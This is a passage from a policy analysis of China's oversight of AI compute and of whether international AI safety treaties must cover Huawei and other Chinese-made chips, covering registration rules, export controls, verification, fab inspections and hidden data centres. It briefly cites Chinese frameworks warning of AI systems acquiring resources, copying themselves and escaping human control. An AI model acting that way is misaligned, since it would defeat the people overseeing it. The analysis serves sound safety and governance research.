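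An order like this requires someone to find out how far each project has got and what is in its racks, and a compute limit would require much the same work. The guidance does not cover data centres that private companies fund themselves, though the planning agency's control over H200 imports affects those companies.

### Registering models

Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. The 2023 rules let officials demand an explanation of the algorithm and of the source, scale and type of the training data, but they do not mention the amount of compute.

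A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for in training data and answers, beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and requires at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable. Companies cannot release an unregistered service to the public, so the regulator has real power over them.

But registration comes after training, when the compute has already been used. The 2023 rules also exempt research and any use that does not serve the public in China. A company could train a very capable model and, without registering it, use it only internally, for instance to design its next model, which is how some of the most worrying scenarios in AI safety begin.

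### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to the Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

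One part, a registration requirement, took effect at once and applies until the final list replaces it. Exporters of the listed technologies must register before they sell them abroad, license them for use there or transfer control of the company that owns them to a foreigner. They must state the recipient, country, technology, intended use and expected price. Exports already under way must also be registered. A ministry spokesperson, in answers that 凤凰网 published, said registration would help the government gauge demand for such exports and prevent risks.

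The draft would also give the ministry some information about Chinese compute abroad. Xinhua reports that Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres in other countries would get automatic licences and could export almost as soon as they reported. The same would apply to companies that release AI technology as open source or have chips made by foreign factories. The state would get a record of these transfers without doing much to slow them.

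The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. It wants to ban exports of technology that AI uses to generate malicious code, and to restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The spokesperson said that non-state groups could use such technology to harm national and common security, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve national defence, though these bans would protect state secrets more than the public.

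However, an export ban does not prevent a Chinese laboratory from developing any of this. The draft excludes technology that is already public and, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners' access to models through programming interfaces. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop the outflow of AI, but is not doing so. The draft would give the ministry more information about Chinese AI abroad but do very little about training in China.

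### Overbuilding, smuggling and the army

Local officials win promotion partly through visible investment, and after 2022 many sponsored AI computing centres without securing customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese outlets, that up to 80 per cent of newly built capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters put usage at 20 to 30 per cent and counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. By then the state planning agency had begun a national assessment and was asking new projects to show that they had power contracts and would be sufficiently used.

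Idle data centres seem inconsistent with the shortage of AI chips that raised prices in 2026. Many of the idle sites probably have small numbers of older chips and are far from customers, and nobody wants to train a large model on them. Some of the figures may also be wrong. A local government that borrowed to build a data centre has reason to exaggerate its use, and an owner hiding a sensitive customer has reason to report chips in use as idle. Without reliable data on use, officials in Beijing could not tell an idle data centre from one that was secretly training a model.

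The central government found out about the glut and cancelled projects only after local governments had spent the money. This suggests it might also act too late to enforce a limit on compute, which would have to work before a training run was finished.

Smuggled chips are a smaller problem for Beijing than for Washington. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in western China, mostly in Xinjiang. Its reporters drew partly on investment approvals, so local officials had evidently seen the plans. American investigators doubted that China had nearly that many of the chips. Smuggling breaks American law, and Chinese officials had no need to look for it until Beijing itself began discouraging Nvidia purchases. Since then, owners have had reason to hide these chips from both governments.

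The largest gap in the state's oversight is probably military compute. China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The planning agency and the internet regulator are civilian bodies. The National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, answers to the commission. Outsiders do not know how much AI compute the armed forces have. Xi Jinping could apply a compute limit to them because he heads both the Communist Party and the commission, but a civilian regulator could not.

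Even on the civilian side, no single body sees a whole training run. The planning agency knows about the building, the grid company about the electricity, Huawei about the chips, and the internet regulator about the finished model, if the developer releases it. To oversee the run, someone would have to combine this information and have the authority to act on it.

### Which rules address dangerous AI

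Beijing addresses extreme AI risks most directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee writes under the internet regulator's guidance. The first version, in 2024, mentioned AI systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The second, in 2025, discussed catastrophic risks in more depth and warned about losing control of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory thought the framework's main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap".

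The committee released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). It treats agents and AI-controlled robots as separate kinds of risk because their actions can have physical effects. The framework says safety measures should match the level of risk, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-check some of them. Neither account mentions a limit on training compute.

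The framework is also voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, describes it in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as a yardstick that regulators can use when they deal with companies. Companies in China may still follow it, because those that depend on the regulator for registration have good reason to take the regulator's advice.

Testing is another weakness. An official from the internet regulator's data and technology centre told state television that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. All three are easier to test than a model's tendency to deceive its developers, so a regulator that cannot yet test them routinely is not ready to judge whether a training run is dangerous.

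Other documents suggest that loss of control is a low priority, though this may be changing. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers. A standards report on agents dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, although it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy. By September 2026, however, the newsletter was reporting that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks.

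China may later adopt binding rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, describes planned safety standards for AI from development to use, and planned legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms. The reports gave no date. A law on computing power could also focus mainly on increasing supply, as the five-year plan does.

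Chinese leaders want both safety and growth. In a July speech, Xi called for openness and development first and then for "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In September, during his state visit to Washington, he said that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree to slow AI development. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). In November, Xi again called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

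China's safety documents discuss the relevant dangers, and its administrative tools cover data centres, but no published rule connects the two. The agencies that track computing capacity in petaflops do so to increase its use rather than to limit it.

### If Beijing ordered a limit

If Xi decided tomorrow that no company could perform a training run above 10^26 operations without permission, he could probably enforce this on the main civilian developers within weeks. There are perhaps a dozen of them, and all need the state's goodwill for registration, imports and electricity. Several Chinese AI companies switched off photo recognition in their chatbots during the university entrance exam in June 2025 to prevent cheating. The largest technology companies also went without most of the H200s they wanted because the planning agency told them to.

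The US government would be slower, as the unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud reporting and the long wait for the Chip Security Act suggest. American companies can also challenge a rule in court, and a new president can withdraw it.

Even if Beijing acted quickly, a developer could move its training to rented chips abroad, or split it among data centres that belong to a friendly local government. The Bitcoin crackdown suggests that nearly all large sites would comply at first, but that compliance would then weaken. Beijing would also have to keep enforcing a rule that slowed its own companies while American ones went ahead. It would probably do that only if it feared the technology itself or had a bargain with Washington.

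People outside China also could not easily tell whether the limit was real. Foreigners could follow the Bitcoin crackdown because miners work on a public network, which records their combined output. Nothing similar exists for AI training. Bloomberg's reporters learned about the Xinjiang data centres from documents that officials could stop publishing. The official figures for the computing network already differ by a factor of eight depending on which platform or kind of capacity they describe. The government could order a dozen companies to stop while quietly allowing one of them, or the army, to continue.

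A strong Chinese state is therefore the best reason to think a limit could work, but it is also a reason for foreigners to doubt it. Western chip controls, by contrast, gave Washington little say over what Chinese developers trained, but American officials knew how many chips they had licensed without relying on Beijing.

### Evidence to look for

Analysts can check the official capacity figures against estimates of chip production. The estimates used earlier put the combined supply from Chinese designers and licensed imports at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the official count is accurate and complete, it should rise from 1.88 million petaflops in March 2026 to roughly 3 million a year later, allowing for some delay in installing the chips. A much smaller rise would mean that many chips had gone to places the count does not cover, or that the production estimates were too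 high. Foreign analysts could look at the rest of the supply chain to find out which.

If the forthcoming monitoring standard requires data centres to report only their capacity and average use, the network will remain a tool for allocating compute. If they must report the customer and duration of every job above a certain size, Beijing would have most of what it needs to enforce a limit on compute, even if the requirement was introduced for another reason.

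There is no well-documented public case of Chinese regulators delaying a leading model because it could help someone make a weapon or because it resisted its developers' control, without also objecting to its political content. One such case would be better evidence of Beijing's purpose than another version of the framework, especially if the model was for internal use and the existing registration rules did not apply.

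If Chinese officials used the new incident channel to report an accident at a Chinese laboratory before foreigners heard of it elsewhere, their later statements about compute would deserve more trust. Silence would be harder to interpret, since there may have been no accident to report.

Military computing would remain hidden. A shortfall in the official count might roughly indicate its size, but chips in a warehouse or an unregistered private cluster would produce the same shortfall as chips in an army data centre.

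## Must an AI safety agreement cover Chinese-made chips?

Premise 5 is that a safety-based compute regime must cover Chinese AI development. If a regime could safely ignore China's own chips, it would matter much less that Western governments cannot control them. Huawei is estimated to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so rules for American companies and the chips they use might be enough. That depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes and how long the rules have to last.

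### Where the proposals draw the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers can make it safe. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Any cluster with more compute than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

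The draft treaty would apply the same rules to Chinese-made chips as to other chips, and its examples of clusters that need monitoring include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" as well as their share of the world's total. China and the United States would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions.

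*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international limits or ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals set thresholds. The table's last column adds the number of H100s needed to reach each ban's threshold in 90 days at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

| Proposal | Ban above (operations) | Approval or licence above | H100s that reach the ban in 90 days |
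|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 430 |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | – | about 4,300 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 430,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 430,000 |

These proposals would apply to Chinese-made chips in different ways. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both include remote off-switches, which Huawei would have to build into its chips. *Building the Pause Button* includes export controls on chipmaking machines, which affect China only while it needs foreign machines. It also includes caps on chip production, which would need Beijing's agreement to apply in China.

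AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A, describes a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) calls it an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. The two countries would show each other all their AI research, then negotiate over what to ban. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. Chinese regulators would therefore oversee Chinese-made chips, and other countries would check their work.

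### Calls to slow the leading companies

Several people at American AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check its figures. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

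A limit on a model's loss does not depend on the hardware, so it would work for a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. But a Chinese developer would have to join voluntarily, and outsiders could not measure the loss of a model the developer kept private.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job they run, with the type of chip and the hours used, and publish what share of their compute goes into making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts this share from 66 to 20 per cent. The sample log lists chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but a company could enter Huawei's Ascend chips in the same way. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, a company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could misreport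 90,000 of them. That error might be tolerable in a scheme to slow companies down but too large for a ban on dangerous training.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China makes few chips, but its leading developers can stay this close partly because they still mostly train on Nvidia chips, and partly because they can learn from methods that others have published. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country fails.

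### The case for leaving out a small producer

A country limited to a few per cent of the leaders' compute could not set the pace of AI development. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei probably made in the whole year.

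Developers also need compute for experiments, many of which fail. A laboratory with few chips can repeat what others have shown to work, but it will struggle to discover as much itself. It would therefore have less to copy if the leading developers slowed down.

The Chinese government may not even want to lead. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through many industries rather than achieve artificial general intelligence. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and DeepSeek openly says its goal is general intelligence.

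One view is that limits on the leading companies would provide most of the safety, and that the US could impose most of those limits alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that the US government might be able to control frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very good security around finished models preserved the American lead.

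But comparing Huawei with Nvidia understates how strong a single Chinese project could be, because Nvidia supplies a whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, an average of 7 to 10 per cent each. If Beijing gave all of Huawei's chips to one project, the project's share of a year's new compute would be roughly a third to a half of that average.

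The same page reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, Horinger, at 7 per cent of today's record size, is about 27 months behind. That is a large gap in a race, but it offers little protection if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability.

### What a tenth of Huawei's output could train

A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous even if an American company had a better one. For risks like this, a regulator needs to know how large a training run China could perform on its own chips, regardless of what the Americans have.

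Suppose one developer obtained a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or 88,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 30 per cent of peak speed,

88,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations.

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article, adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. The hypothetical Chinese run would use at least twice as much compute as any of these models.

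backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could now produce a similar model with about 10^26. If so, the Chinese run would be large enough for a model like Fable 5, provided the developer knew those methods. It would still be too small for the next generation, which Nesov expects to take about 1.5 × 10^27.

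The 88,000 H100-equivalents would reach MIRI's ban threshold in about 11 hours and the *Pause Button* threshold in a little over four days, but they would need about 15 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. An agreement with a limit of 10^27 FLOP could therefore leave out Chinese-made chips for now with little risk that anyone would use them to exceed it. But that limit would also permit models as capable as most of those that Anthropic released in 2026, so it would suit only people who think such models are safe enough.

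### Why the run would be harder than the arithmetic suggests

The chips would be spread among Huawei's many customers, so someone would have to bring them together. At the current generation's speed, 88,000 H100-equivalents is about 176,000 Ascends, whereas Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra MoE model on only about 6,000. DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascends in one data centre suggests that bringing the chips together is possible.

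Weaker software would also slow the run. DeepSeek found that Huawei's earlier 910C achieved about three-quarters of the performance its specifications imply. If the new chips had the same problem and the developer could use only 15 per cent of their peak speed, the run would total about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is still within the range Anthropic described.

A government that badly wanted the model could divert enough chips from serving users to train it. Using a tenth of Huawei's annual output for 90 days would take only 2.5 per cent of the computing time that a year's production provides in a year. The company that diverted the chips would lose revenue, because Epoch AI finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. The government would find it harder to spare the chips for a whole research programme, with many experiments and failed runs before the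 one that worked.

### How long an exemption would stay safe

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a developer would need to match the hypothetical run in 90 days.

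| Years from now | If efficiency improves sixfold a year | If it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 | 15,000 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 410 | 3,300 |

Suppose the leaders stopped improving their models altogether, while a country with 4 per cent of their compute carried on. It would need a 25-fold gain to catch up. If its efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, that takes

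ln 25 ÷ ln g years,

or 1.8 years at sixfold and 2.9 years at threefold. If the country also doubled its chips every year, the times would fall to 1.3 and 1.8 years.

Progress would probably slow if the leaders stopped, because they do much of the research. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Plan A would instead publish the research, which would give a hidden project every new method. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes that training frontier models on compute too small or scattered to track will not become feasible for ten years. That period may be shorter if the models need less compute than expected.

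A regime that left out China's chips might therefore work for a slowdown of a year or two, but it would be a poor basis for MIRI's treaty, which might have to last for decades. Premise 5 is more plausible the longer a regime needs to last and the lower its limit.

### Training a dangerous model and using it widely

Developers train a model once, but they need chips for as long as anyone uses it. As RAND argued, China's limited chip supply restricts wide use of AI more than it restricts a few priority projects. Deploying AI agents across an economy or armed forces would take millions of chips.

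Some dangers require far fewer chips. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's large models has about 450 billion active parameters, which implies 9 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10 per cent of their peak speed, the 88,000 H100-equivalents that trained the model could generate nearly 10 million tokens a second, enough to run almost 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. That would be far too few to serve a country of 1.4 billion people, but enough for a very large hacking campaign or a large team of automated AI researchers, and a single copy might be enough to help someone design a pathogen.

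Chinese developers also often publish their models for anyone to download. If one of them trained a dangerous model on Ascend chips and released it, people in any country could run it on Nvidia chips, so Huawei's limited output would no longer restrict its use. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, which is one reason they want to prevent dangerous models from being trained. They also propose a lower cap of 10^23 operations on modifying public models.

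### Counting China's chips with its consent

Western governments cannot order inspectors into Chinese factories, but a treaty could give them access. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would track chips from the factory to the data centre, beginning with the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft also suggests monitoring EUV lithography machines. China's fabs have none, so inspectors would have to monitor their older DUV machines.

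Covering Chinese-made chips would be fairly practical, because inspectors could concentrate on SMIC and CXMT. They would compare the number of wafers a fab processed with the number of working chips it declared, and then check these figures against the memory, packaging and finished systems.

Slightly understating a fab's yield could hide a lot of compute. Suppose SMIC used 60,000 wafers a year for Ascends and told inspectors that 35 per cent of the dies worked, when 40 per cent did. The extra dies would make more than 200,000 chips, or about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to count the dies themselves and watch the fab destroy the faulty ones. MIRI's draft treats a broken chip as a working one until someone certifies that it no longer exists. Counting HBM would provide a second check, but it would miss Ascends that use slower memory, though these are less suited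 to training.

Chips already in use pose a similar problem. The draft gives each country 120 days to register its clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and to move them into declared facilities. China's official count of its AI compute in March 2026 was nominally equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. If a declaration of that size omitted 5 per cent, the missing chips could perform the hypothetical run. Plan A aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips. If it missed 1.5 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China can use, the roughly 42,000 left untracked could perform 10^26 operations in about three months.

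Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A predicts a secret project on smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. That may well be true, but this is again the argument from relative compute, which gives little comfort if a model that has fallen behind can still do great harm.

After finding the chips, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with any others. That would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but make a large training run very inefficient. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the company's code. China might resist this limit more than the United States would, because Huawei's systems rely more heavily on such connections.

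Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. For Chinese jobs, they would probably need some Ascend chips in a data centre that both governments trusted. Software that recognises training from a chip's activity is another option. Ansari cites tests in which it was right 95 per cent of the time, but the users in those tests were not trying to disguise their work.

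| Step | What it needs from China | Does it depend on Western parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring fabs, memory plants and data centres | Honest declarations | No |
| Counting dies, memory and finished chips | Access to factories | No |
| Checking output against records from foreign scanners | Access to the scanners | Yes |
| Inspecting data centres with cameras and power meters | Access to data centres | No |
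| Limiting connections between chips | Access and changes to networks | No |
| Counting operations on each chip | Huawei's help with the design | No |
| Satellite images and informants | No formal consent | No |
| Cutting off supplies after a violation | Nothing | Yes |

Most of these steps would work equally well if China made every part of its chips.

### Looking for chips that nobody declared

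Governments would also search for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search would be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous models came to need less compute. Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is large. One program that analyses satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

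These limits apply to owners who are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. The hypothetical run falls within that range. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, which would make a hidden site somewhat easier to find.

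A developer could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together as distributed training methods improve. Eighteen sites of that size would provide the compute for the hypothetical run, and each could be too small for satellites to find reliably.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match the hypothetical run with 10,000 H100-equivalents in about 15 months. At threefold, it would take about two years. After that, an agreement would rely increasingly on informants, purchase records and an accurate count of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about counting new chips because few companies make the essential parts. But the three HBM makers they name are all non-Chinese, and CXMT now makes HBM in China. Halting production there would require Beijing's cooperation.

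### Coerced and negotiated coverage

Western governments can bring Chinese compute under an agreement either by withholding something China needs or by negotiating rules that China accepts. Coercion works without trust, but only while China needs foreign supplies. A negotiated agreement can cover every chip in the country, but China can refuse it, cheat or withdraw.

Nuclear arms control has used both inspections and export controls. The START I treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain former missile plants and sometimes X-ray them. Soviet missiles did not depend on American parts, so the United States could not have enforced these treaties by withholding supplies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports that could help countries build nuclear weapons.

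The Soviet missile treaties are encouraging, but missiles are easier to regulate than chips. Armies have relatively few missiles, and companies do not need them to serve customers. Chinese and American inspectors would have to inspect hundreds of thousands of machines that contain trade secrets.

China might want an agreement even without pressure. A country with far less compute gains more than its rival from a ban on the largest training runs. Denying China chips could therefore make Beijing more willing to accept limits, as long as it expected to stay behind. If it expected to catch up within a few years, it would have more reason to wait.

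Neither government seems ready for anything this ambitious. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that AI risk was at the top of their agenda. It advised against relying on them to slow AI down, but also against ruling out the possibility that they would.

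Access to foreign chips and chipmaking machines could still help persuade China to negotiate. Under MIRI's draft, members could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, while outsiders would usually be refused. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines between members. This offer is worth more to China while it still wants Nvidia's chips and ASML's machines. Western governments can also offer access to their markets. A Chinese developer that sells a model in the European Union has to follow EU rules on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever chips it used.

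Withdrawing supplies would punish cheating too slowly to stop a training run in progress. The hypothetical cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 44 days, and a ban on servicing lithography machines would not affect chips that China already had. The threat of lost future production could still deter cheating.

Plan A relies on a much faster threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long, because AI might improve very quickly in that time or the cheating country might copy its model elsewhere before losing the data centre. The threat would not depend on who made the chips, but it would be far more dangerous to carry out than an export ban.

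China's own fabs may matter more if an agreement collapses than if China cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the breakdown of a deal is probably a bigger risk than a secret project. If China left an agreement while its fabs still needed foreign servicing, Western governments could slow the growth of its compute, whereas a China that made everything itself could expand as fast as its factories allowed. MIRI's draft guards against this by letting the council cap each year's chip production. Its rules are also stricter for selling chipmaking machines than for selling chips, because a country could build up its fabs and then leave.

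Beijing would also worry that Washington could withdraw from the agreement with far more chips and better fabs than China has. China could retaliate by withholding heavy rare earths, but that option will probably last only a few more years.
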